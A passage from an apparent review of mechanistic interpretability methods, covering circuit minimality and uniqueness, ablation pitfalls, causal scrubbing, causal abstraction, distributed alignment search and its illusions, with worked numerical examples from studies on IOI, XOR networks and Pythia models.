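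The failures on minimality have a clearer practical meaning. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit, and about 50% in the Greater-Than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. This is compatible with the earlier finding that every IOI head matters. Shi and colleagues removed edges while leaving the rest of the circuit intact, so redundant components looked unnecessary, whereas Wang and colleagues could first remove the components that compensated for them. A backup head may therefore be unnecessary for explaining how the model normally works but essential for explaining how it responds to damage.

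Although the four hand-found circuits fall short of the ideal, two more lenient tests against random circuits showed that they are far from arbitrary. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, presumably because a random selection of that size still tends to miss something important. Ablating any of the four circuits did more harm than ablating a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model.

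However, the amount of damage caused by ablating a circuit does not reliably measure how good the circuit is. For IOI and Greater-Than, resampling the circuit's edges did more damage than resampling all of the model's edges, though this did not happen with zero ablation. Resampling every edge gives the model's ordinary output on the other prompt, whereas resampling only the circuit's edges mixes signals from two prompts.

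### Necessary for this task or for any task

Ablation can also exaggerate a component's role in a task. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026), a small single-author preprint, gives an example. Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options such as Paris and Stockholm. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons that had a strong effect when zero-ablated. Zeroing all 12 cut the margin (the right option's logit minus the wrong one's) by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. The selected neurons also mattered for rephrased questions, and zeroing them on ten new questions cut the margin by 24%.

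These results would usually count in the group's favour, but the margin barely moved when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions. The activations were about 2.5 in size and typically differed from their average by only 0.12, so they were nearly the same on every question. The model relied on a roughly constant signal, and nothing in the experiment suggests that this signal carried information about Paris. By Craver's test of mutual manipulability, the neurons look like a background condition, which the model needs in order to answer but which doesn't help determine the answer it gives. Resampling from other questions of the same kind can detect this, unlike a comparison with random neurons.

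A component may also carry information that varies between inputs and still do the same job for every task. Li and Subramani (2026) tested for this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models with two to four billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, questions about object colours, and an easier and a harder set of science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they made a circuit from the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit was the set of components that appeared in at least half of these circuits. They repeated this with single MLP neurons, using two attribution methods each time: EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), which calculates the gradient by different rules.

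They measured three things:

- Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit.
- Necessity is the extra accuracy lost by zero-ablating the task's circuit instead of a random set of the same size and mix of component types, divided by the intact model's accuracy.
- The specificity gap is the loss of accuracy on a task from ablating its own circuit, minus the average loss on that task from ablating the other tasks' circuits.

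If ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and ablating the other circuits lowers it by an average of 58 points, the specificity gap is two points.

| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

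Circuits of whole components were consistent across examples, and they were clearly necessary for every task except Boolean logic. But ablating a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task only slightly more than ablating another task's circuit did. Circuits of neurons were far more specific, but almost none of the neurons in one example's circuit also appeared in half of the other examples' circuits. IOI was an exception, since ablating its neuron circuit did not change accuracy on the task. Mean ablation gave similar results for components, with gaps of 1.6 points for EAP-IG and 6.9 for RelP.

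Much of the overlap comes from MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. One of the three shared attention heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, which every prompt has. In the two Gemma 2 models, more than 93% of the components in the EAP-IG circuits were MLP blocks. An example's circuit in Gemma 2 has room for about 23 components, and the model has only 26 MLP blocks, so circuits for any two tasks would almost certainly overlap. It would also be hard to find enough MLP blocks outside such a circuit for a matched random set. The low specificity is therefore good evidence that whole MLP blocks are too coarse a unit, but it doesn't show that the models use one method for all six tasks, because two tasks could rely on different neurons in the same block.

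Even when Li and Subramani ablated only the components that one task's circuit had and another's lacked, for most tasks this damaged other tasks about as much as the intended one. Addition was the exception, as ablating its exclusive components removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the others. In the one model where they tried sparse features, feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. They did not test larger models or tasks that require several steps of generated text.

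Comparing a circuit with those for other tasks is the control that matters for showing that it is specific to its task. *MechRL* uses "specificity" for a comparison with a random circuit of the same size. A circuit of general-purpose parts could easily pass that test, because the random circuit would lack those parts.

### How much of a group is needed

Even a group of neurons with a specific effect may include some that the effect doesn't require. In a second study, Yavuz used two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the intermediate answer is Simba and the final answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations at the last token with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). Three models with one to two billion parameters each answered 10 or 11 of the two-step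 questions well enough to be included. Replacing the 12 neurons' activations made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while doing the same to 12 random neurons never did.

Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. Across all the questions, the smallest such subset ranged from one to eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer.

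The patched groups had much weaker effects on other two-step questions, so they were more specific than the neurons in the capital-city study. Part of their effect was still general disruption, since patching in activations from a two-step question unrelated to Simba also lowered the margin between the final and intermediate answers by roughly 85% to 92%.

A simpler explanation for the separate subsets than backup is that many neurons each support the answer a little. If the subsets were backups for each other, replacing just one would leave the answer unchanged, but replacing any one of them changes it. Suppose the margin is 3, and replacing any one neuron lowers it by 1.1. Any three neurons are then enough to change the answer, and a group of 12 contains four separate sets of three. Yavuz's data roughly fit this explanation, since the effect of replacing several neurons was close to the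 sum of their individual effects. Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger one. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, and the search covered only 12 preselected neurons per question, so the exact counts mean little. But the number of neurons needed to change an answer clearly depends on the original margin, so researchers who report such a group should report the margin too.

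## Testing what the parts are said to compute

Ablating a component gives the same result whatever a researcher thinks it computes, so testing an interpretation requires experiments whose expected results depend on it. Suppose an attention head passes on only one piece of information. Replacing the head's activation with its activation on any other input where that information is the same should then leave the model's output unchanged. If the information differs, the replacement should change the output in a predictable way.

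### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a general test based on safe replacements. The researcher first states a hypothesis in three parts: a graph of the model's computation, a smaller graph of the interpretation, and a list of which component carries out which step.

For example, suppose a model reads three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is greater than 3. According to the hypothesis, component A checks the first number, B checks the second and D combines the results. Component C also feeds into D, but has no role in the hypothesis. Two kinds of replacement should then do no harm:

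- A's activation on (5, 6, 7) can be swapped for its activation on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both.
- C's activation can come from any input, and so can the second and third numbers that A receives.

Causal scrubbing makes all the permitted replacements at once:

1. Choose a random reference input and start from the model's output.
2. For each component that feeds the output and has a role in the hypothesis, choose a random input that gives the same value for that role as the reference does. For the components without a role, choose one random input to share.
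3. Work backwards in the same way from each component with a role, using its newly chosen input as the reference.
4. Run the model on the resulting mixture and measure its loss (the error that training tries to reduce) against the right answer for the original reference.
5. Repeat many times and average the losses.

A score of 100% means the loss is the same as the intact model's, and 0% means it is as high as when the right answers are shuffled among the inputs.

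Redwood Research tried this on a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. "(())" is balanced, while "(()" has unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. "())(" has equal numbers but closes a bracket that was never opened. The interpretation made three claims:

1. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 check that the numbers are equal and that the string starts with an opening bracket, while head 2.1 checks that no bracket closes without a partner.
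2. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 rely on the first bracket's position, where they find out which bracket it is and, from head 0.0, what proportion of all the brackets are opening ones.
3. Head 2.1 collects the result of a separate check at every position.

The first two claims together scored 88%, the first and third 84%, and all three 72%. Some drop was expected, because more specific claims permit more replacements and the test of the full hypothesis combined as many as 51 inputs in a single run. Redwood Research concluded that the interpretation was subtly wrong, either because it missed some paths or did not identify exactly which features the model uses.

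A score of 72% is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that ignored the string could score 87%. The intact model's loss was 0.0003, and shuffling the answers raised it to 4.30, so 72% corresponds to a loss of about 1.2. About 26% of the strings were balanced, and a program that always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of about 0.57. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the scrubbed model stays very confident and this loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Still, 72% doesn't mean the hypothesis explains 72% of the mechanism.

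The method was more informative about induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. On the simple account, an induction head looks for tokens whose preceding token matches the current one. This account scored only 35% in a two-layer model without MLP blocks. The score rose to 86% when the researchers expanded the account so that the head could compare three consecutive tokens and use more information from the first layer. The simple account had therefore left out much of what the heads do.

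### False hypotheses with perfect scores

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) tested the method on small programs whose workings were known. One program added four digits from left to right, and each of 24 hypotheses specified a different order. As intended, the loss grew with the number of steps a hypothesis got wrong.

On other programs, false hypotheses scored 100%. One program is supposed to report whether two bits differ but just returns the first bit, so it is wrong half the time. Under the false hypothesis that it returns the second bit, scrubbing replaces the first bit at random, and the program is still wrong half the time. Another program adds some digits and a final number that is either 1 or −1, then mistakenly adds 2, so its error is always 2. Under the false hypothesis that the final number is irrelevant, scrubbing makes the error 0 in a quarter of cases, 2 in half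 and 4 in a quarter, so the average is still 2. Checking inputs one at a time would show that both hypotheses are false.

Correlated features can also hide errors in a hypothesis. In an earlier version of the bracket hypothesis, heads 1.0 and 2.0 checked only for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. That version scored 88%, and adding the check on the first bracket raised the score to 93%. The 88% alone would not have shown that a check was missing, because the two versions agree on most strings. If two features always occur together in the data, causal scrubbing can't distinguish them at all.

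As with faithfulness scores, a hypothesis can score too well if it leaves out components that work against the right answer. Testing a hypothesis that treats a whole sorting procedure as one step also can't show which sorting algorithm the model uses. For that, the researcher has to include the intermediate steps as separate nodes in the graph. Redwood Research suggested letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis to make its score as bad as possible, which would expose some of these omissions.

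Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's inventors, later wrote that he didn't really know what the scores meant, and that poor scores for existing explanations had helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability. Another researcher replied that explanations of small models trained on modular arithmetic had held up quite well.

### Causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing mostly checks that permitted replacements don't worsen the network's performance. Interchange interventions also test replacements that should change the answer. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S = x + y, stores S at some location L, and then adds z.

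With (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 6) as the source, replacing S in the algorithm with its source value gives 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher then runs the network on the base input but replaces the activation at L with its activation on the source. If L holds x + y, the network should also output 12.

This one pair isn't enough to show which sum L holds, because L could hold a different sum and the network could still output 12. The table shows what the network would output in each case, assuming the rest of the network supplies whatever L doesn't hold.

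| What L holds | Answer with source (4, 5, 6) | Answer with source (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 6 | 6 |
| x | 9 | 9 |
| x + y | 12 | 14 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| y + z | 12 | 17 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 20 |

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of tested pairs on which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. The three-digit inputs here form a million ordered pairs, few enough to test them all. A location that holds x + y would score 100%. One that holds only x would score 10%, because the two answers would match only when the base and the source have the same y.

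An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if researchers can assign a separate group of the network's internal variables to each variable in the algorithm, so that interventions on the two have matching effects. Some of the network's variables may be left over. In the example, the condition for S is

algorithm's answer(base, S ← source) = network's answer(base, L ← source), for every base and source

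A similar condition must hold for the location that stores z. If both conditions hold, the researcher knows what information each location contains and, unlike with a probe, how the network uses it.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) extends this definition to features spread over many neurons, and shows that activation patching, ablation and causal scrubbing can all be described in the same terms. It also uses IIA to measure how close an imperfect match is. Researchers usually apply the definition this way because real networks rarely match a simple algorithm on every pair.

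The 2021 paper applied the test to BERT, a 2018 language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences combined words such as "every", "no" and "not". BERT was right 88% of the time and partly matched an algorithm that compares the two sentences phrase by phrase. An older type of network, which was right only 46% of the time, didn't match it.

### Distributed alignment search

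To run an interchange intervention, researchers must decide where in the network a variable might be. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, they can miss a causal structure the network has if they test the wrong locations. The problem is harder when a variable is spread over several neurons, each of which also carries other information.

Suppose two neurons store S and z in the addition network as follows:

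- neuron 1 = 0.6S − 0.8z
- neuron 2 = 0.8S + 0.6z

Replacing neuron 1's value on the input (1, 2, 3) with its value on (4, 5, 6) makes the network answer 5.76, and doing the same with neuron 2 alone gives 15.24. Neither neuron holds S, but the combination 0.6 × neuron 1 + 0.8 × neuron 2 equals S exactly. Replacing the value of that combination in the same way, while keeping z fixed, changes the neurons from (−0.6, 4.2) to (3, 9), and the network answers 12.

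Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such combinations automatically. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2024). The method works in four steps:

1. Rotate the activation vector, so that each new coordinate is a weighted combination of the original neurons.
2. Replace a chosen number of the new coordinates with their values on the source input.
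3. Rotate the vector back and let the network finish its computation.
4. Compare the network's answer with the algorithm's, and use gradient descent to adjust the rotation so that they agree more often.

Training changes only the rotation, not the network's weights. The researcher then measures IIA on pairs that weren't used for training. The search selects directions for their effect when swapped, so a high IIA does not establish that the network itself uses the direction in the same way.

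### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed that swapping activations along a direction can affect the output through a pathway that is normally inactive. Their argument uses disconnected directions, which vary with the variable of interest but have no effect on the output, and dormant directions, which can affect the output but normally stay constant.

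For example, suppose a network stores its input x in three neurons as (x, 0, x) and computes

output = 0 × neuron 1 + 2 × neuron 2 + 1 × neuron 3

The output is always x. Neuron 3 produces it, while neuron 1 is disconnected and neuron 2 is dormant. The neuron values are (1, 0, 1) for a base input of 1 and (5, 0, 5) for a source input of 5. Replacing neuron 3's base value with its source value gives (1, 0, 5) and the expected output of 5.

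We now swap along the direction that combines neurons 1 and 2 equally. The average of the two neurons is 0.5 on the base and 2.5 on the source, so the swap adds 2 to each and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, again a perfect result. But neuron 2 is now 2, a value it never takes in normal use. The swap transferred information from neuron 1 to neuron 2, although the network contains no such connection.

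One check is to remove the disconnected part of the direction and repeat the swap. In this example, only neuron 2 remains, and swapping it changes nothing because it is 0 on both inputs. Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. Swapping a direction in an MLP block affected which name the model gave the higher probability in IOI, but most of the effect disappeared when they removed the part that the block's output weights map to zero.

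In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, so a test based on it can reject good explanations. They also attributed the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions.

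A disconnected part is not enough to discredit a direction. In the addition example, the output depends only on S + z, not on S − z. The direction for S is an equal mixture of the two, yet it holds exactly S. Disconnected parts are also common in real models. Each MLP block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its neuron activations have no effect on what it writes.

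The more serious warning sign is that the part which affects the output normally stays constant. Researchers can check for this by seeing whether a swap produces activations outside their usual range. The two sides also have some common ground, since Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the 2024 conference version of the original paper.

### Arbitrarily complex maps

A rotation is a simple map from a network's activations to an algorithm's variables, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a simple one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be as complex as one likes, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. They consider only interventions with values that real inputs could produce, and assume that:

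- the possible inputs can be listed, as finite strings of text can
- every layer has a different activation for every input, so no information about the input is lost
- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer
- the steps of the algorithm can be matched, in order, to parts of the network
- the network gives the right answers, and so agrees with the algorithm

The first two assumptions mean that each activation comes from only one input. A complex enough map can therefore recover the value of any variable in the algorithm from the activation, even if the network never computes that variable. After a swap, the map can produce an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

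The proof shows that such a map exists but not that training could find it, so the paper also reports experiments. In one, a small network had to determine whether two pairs of vectors were alike, meaning that the vectors matched in both pairs or in neither. With the most complex map, IIA exceeded 80% even when the network's weights were random, although guessing would be right about half the time.

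The other main experiment tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on IOI. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. A complex map reached an IIA of 100% in models of every size with random weights. It could also align the algorithm, less accurately, with the fully trained 31-million and 70-million-parameter models, which had not learned the task. In the largest model, IIA was close to 100% throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps.

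These results show that a complex map can supply computation that the network doesn't perform. Researchers can limit this by restricting the map, but each restriction depends on an assumption about how networks represent information.

| Map | What the researcher may swap | Assumption about representation |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Selected neurons | Each variable has its own neurons |
| Linear (as in DAS) | Coordinates after a rotation | Each variable occupies a linear subspace, such as a direction or plane |
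| Non-linear | Coordinates after a flexible but reversible transformation | Variables may have curved or more complicated representations |

In the largest Pythia model, IIA with a linear map followed the model's performance more closely and approached 100% only at the end of training. This fits the view that the model represents the variable linearly, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn that intuition into a formal argument. IIA with a linear map sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so the linear maps may also have learned part of the task. Allowing only linear maps could miss real structure if networks represent some concepts non-linearly, as some evidence suggests.

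One reply to the theorem is that it concerns maps that overfit, so researchers should test whether a map generalises. This check is useful only if the test inputs differ from the training inputs in ways that matter to the hypothesis. Sutter and colleagues trained and tested maps for IOI on different names, and IIA was low on the unseen names. Their other test sets also contained new inputs, but the complex maps did well on them.

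Sutter and colleagues recommend using a linear map when there is independent reason to expect linear representations, and otherwise reporting how accuracy changes with the map's complexity. They know of no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much. The theorem doesn't undermine every interchange intervention. In the addition example with a fixed location L, the researcher fits no map, so a perfect match can't be an artefact of one.

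### Four axioms and a logic puzzle

Another limit of IIA is that it compares only final answers. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing intermediate steps directly as well. It treats both the network and its interpretation as programs divided into the same number of steps. For each step, the researcher supplies an abstraction function, which turns the network's activations into the interpretation's symbols, and a concretisation function, which turns symbols back into activations.

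There are four main axioms, each of which allows an error rate of at most ε:

| | One step at a time | All steps from the input onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Compare intermediate results | Component equivalence: translate the network's activations before a step, apply the interpretation's version of the step, and check the result against the network's translated result | Prefix equivalence: run the interpretation from the input to a given step and check its result against the network's translated result |
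| Compare final answers | Component replaceability: replace one step of the network with the interpretation's version and check that the answer stays the same | Prefix replaceability: replace every step up to a given point and check that the answer stays the same |

The tests from the input onwards are necessary because small errors can add up. If each of ten steps is wrong on 1% of inputs, the single-step tests guarantee only that the overall error rate is at most 10%. With 100 such steps, that limit rises to 100%, so the single-step tests no longer rule out any overall error rate.

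To estimate an error rate, researchers count violations on a sample of test inputs and calculate a confidence interval. If they find none in 1,000 inputs, for example, the 95% interval runs from 0 to about 0.4%.

The main case study is a small transformer with two blocks, trained to solve a logic problem called 2-SAT. Each input is a formula, which is a list of conditions such as "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or not x₂", and the model has to output whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all. Making x₀ true and the other two variables false, for example, satisfies both of these conditions. The training and test data contained a million formulas with a solution and a million without, each with ten conditions and up to five variables.

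Palumbo and colleagues concluded that the first block breaks the formula into its conditions and that the second evaluates them under different combinations of true and false values. Five variables have only 32 such combinations, so a small model can do this. The researchers interpreted the first block from its attention patterns alone. For the second, they fitted decision trees, which describe a computation as a series of yes-or-no questions. They report that the resulting interpretation satisfies the axioms.

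Tests based on the axioms also supported an earlier explanation of how a small transformer does modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. The original evidence for that explanation resembled the two single-step tests but didn't check whether errors accumulated.

Causal abstraction and causal scrubbing usually leave out direct comparisons of intermediate results. These comparisons use an abstraction function, which works much like a probe and so may find information that the network doesn't use. The replacement tests help guard against this, but they depend on the researcher's choice of translations. Very flexible translations could do some of the computation themselves, as in Sutter and colleagues' experiments. Palumbo and colleagues describe their axioms as necessary for a valid interpretation but possibly not sufficient.

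## Uniqueness: whether the evidence picks out one circuit

Two different circuits can both pass every test described so far. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions allow only one value for each of its parameters. For example, someone who knows only that two numbers add up to 10 can't identify either number. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to interpretability, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of criteria.

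Two different descriptions of a network can both be true, for example if one describes single neurons and the other describes whole layers. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible only if they address the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

Philosophers of science call this problem underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits rival theories equally well. A new experiment can sometimes decide between the theories, but not always. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities but make identical predictions, so no experiment could favor one over the other. Two circuits that fit the current evidence equally well may still be distinguishable, because researchers can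 set any activation in a network to any value. They may not yet have run the experiment that would distinguish the two.

### Two sufficient pathways

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) works through a very small example. The input X is either 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output Y is 1 if at least one of them is 1:

A = X, B = X, Y = A or B

The output therefore always equals the input. The four candidate circuits contain neither node, A alone, B alone, or both. To test a circuit, the researcher sets the nodes outside it to 0 and compares its output with the model's. If X is 1 with probability p, the empty circuit is wrong with probability p, because it always outputs 0. The other three circuits are never wrong, so the researcher can't use faithfulness to choose between them.

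Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the circuit with both nodes, the only one that describes the whole model, and leaves a tie between A alone and B alone. Exchanging A and B leaves the model unchanged, so no other preference can break the tie unless it treats the two nodes differently.

Interventions on single nodes distinguish between circuits that otherwise fit the evidence equally well. The researcher sets one node in the model to 0 or 1 and compares the output with what each circuit predicts. A circuit predicts no change if the node lies outside it, because the test already holds that node at 0.

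| Intervention | Model's output | A alone predicts | B alone predicts | Both nodes predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | X | X | X |
| Set A to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |

The circuit with only A and the circuit with only B each predict two rows incorrectly, and only the circuit with both nodes predicts every row correctly. A researcher who set A to 0 and checked only whether the output changed would have concluded that A was unnecessary. The same experiment becomes informative when its result is compared with each circuit's prediction. Wang and colleagues' completeness test detects the missing copy in their toy model for the same reason.

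### Exhaustive search in small networks

Language models have far too many possible circuits to list. Méloux and colleagues therefore trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They used it to test two strategies for finding an explanation:

- "Where-then-what" starts by finding a circuit that reproduces the behaviour, then interprets its parts. Most of the work on IOI follows this strategy.
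- "What-then-where" starts with an algorithm, then searches the network for internal states that match the algorithm's variables under interchange interventions. Distributed alignment search follows this strategy.

The where-then-what search first ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. It then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate. The same neuron can be read as more than one gate. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if every value above 0.25 counts as true, and AND if only values above 0.75 do. The 85 circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

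A what-then-where search can start from many algorithms. One computes XOR as "x or y, but not both", while another checks separately for "x without y" and "y without x". Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas of limited depth that compute XOR, but tested only two algorithms on this network. They found 159 ways to map these two algorithms onto the network's neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

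These counts overstate the number of distinct ideas. The circuit search did not require minimal circuits, so a working circuit and a larger one that contains it count separately. Still, the two algorithms have different intermediate steps, and interchange interventions did not distinguish between them. The two-pathway example shows that interventions can rule out rival hypotheses, but interchange intervention accuracy is measured for one hypothesis at a time, so a perfect score for one algorithm doesn't rule out a perfect score for another that uses different neurons.

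The problem grew with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for where-then-what and from 8 to 3,700 for what-then-where. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but it did not clearly fall further beyond four gates. This gives some reason to hope that models with many tasks have fewer rival explanations, but even the networks trained on six gates were tiny. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear there has to show why.

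### Two IOI circuits with 4.1% overlap

Chen and colleagues searched for rival circuits in GPT-2 small. They trained a mask over the model's edges to select a set that could do IOI with all other edges set to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, or 4.1% of the edges that appeared in either. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. Both circuits gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every test sentence.

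Most of the variety arose without the penalty. In 20 searches that differed only in their random starting points, just 20 edges appeared in every circuit. With the penalty, this number fell to 11. Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 small contains many mechanisms for IOI, all of them active in normal use.

The search leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it can only select connections the model already has. But it rewards any selection that gives the right answer, including one that works in a way the intact model doesn't. The smallest circuit the search found shows how this could happen. It has three edges, which lead from the input to the first MLP block, from that block to the values of head 10.7, and from the head to the output. On its own, this circuit chose the right name 86.7% of the time.

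In Wang and colleagues' account, head 10.7 is a Negative Name Mover, which attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit. In the three-edge circuit, nothing reaches the head's queries or keys, so it must attend equally to every token. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once. If the head lowers a name's logit each time the name occurs, the logit for "John" falls about twice as much, leaving "Mary" with the higher one. This method would work for IOI, but the search would have created it by cutting off the inputs that normally direct the head's attention. An easy check would be to test the circuit on sentences in which "Mary" also occurs twice, where the method should fail.

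Other experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that the intact model doesn't depend on this chain. When they removed any one of its three edges from the full model, accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher. Removing any two lowered it to about 31%, but removing one edge already breaks the chain, so this loss must involve other routes. They also looked for circuits that avoided all three edges. They found none with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task, but succeeded when they separated the sentences by the order of the names. That task is easier because, within one order, the right answer is always the first name or always the second, so a circuit can succeed without detecting which name is repeated.

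The amount of overlap also depends on what the search has to preserve and how it ablates edges. With another mask-based method, the least similar pair of IOI circuits shared 34% of their edges when the circuits had to match the model's whole output distribution, but only 6.4% when they only had to give the right answer. Chen and colleagues varied the order in which ACDC visited the attention heads within each layer. With resampling, 174 of the 608 edges selected in at least one run appeared in every run, compared with 302 of 6,951 with zero ablation. A stricter target and a less disruptive ablation both make the circuits more alike, but they still don't yield a single circuit.

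Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. If the answer depends on a sum of small contributions, many subsets of those contributions will be enough to produce it. Suppose that 100 edges each add 0.1 to the margin between two names, and that a circuit needs a margin of 3 to pass. Any 30 of these edges will pass, so three circuits could pass without sharing an edge. The intact model uses all 100, so the three circuits would be samples from one distributed mechanism rather than three separate mechanisms.

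One result fits this explanation better than it fits independent pathways. When Chen and colleagues removed the first of their two circuits, the rest of the model chose the right name only 46% of the time, even though it still contained all but 96 edges of the second circuit. If the two were independent routes like A and B, the second should have kept working. Losing the shared edges might explain the failure, but then the circuits are less separate than their 4.1% overlap suggests.

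### Different edges, similar behaviour

Makou and colleagues tested whether structural differences between circuits reflect different computations. In their copying task, each prompt contained five random tokens, a target, ten other tokens, and the original five again, and the model had to produce the target. They drew the tokens from one of four word-frequency bands, ranging from rare to very common, or from a mixture of all four. For each of these five conditions, they ran ACDC three times in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

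In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared an average of 38.5% of their combined edges, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands. This difference was small but statistically reliable. Most of the variation between circuits also appeared between repeated runs on the same band.

To test whether the differences mattered, Makou and colleagues added the edges specific to one band to the core of edges that appeared in all five conditions. The gain in accuracy on the other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on that band. In the four larger models, edges found in at least three of the five conditions accounted for at least 99% of the difference in accuracy between the core and the full circuits. They call this pattern "phantom specialization", meaning that the circuits look specialised but work about equally well on all bands.

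A null result is convincing only if the test could have detected a difference. The researchers therefore trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or answering from a memorised table, depending on the prompt's first token. Ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. In these models, circuits for different rules shared 21% of their edges, while circuits from repeated searches on the same rule shared 79%. The edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

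The core in Pythia-1.4B had the largest gap between source-level and edge-level evaluation, at 85 percentage points. A source-level test would have made this core look nearly sufficient, although it needs further edges.

Some of the other evidence that the circuits are interchangeable is weaker. Swapping the residual stream at the final token between prompts from different bands made the four larger models output the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. But the swaps that worked best were in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24, where the model may already have computed the answer. They show that the model represents its answers in the same form for rare and common words, but not that it computes them in the same way.

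Makou and colleagues also report that pairs of circuits in these models were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of examples. The circuits' average accuracy ranged from 88% to 96%, and two unrelated circuits with the same accuracy in this range would agree on roughly 79% to 92%. The argument therefore depends mainly on how well the edges transfer between bands. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement found similar transfer.

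### One task, thousands of analyses

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) asks what would happen if a company used a circuit as legal documentation. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation that covers "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". The wording Mahale quotes doesn't mention circuits, but they could plausibly supply part of this content. A filed explanation would be of little use if a second analyst, using the same software with other reasonable settings, would have filed a contradictory one.

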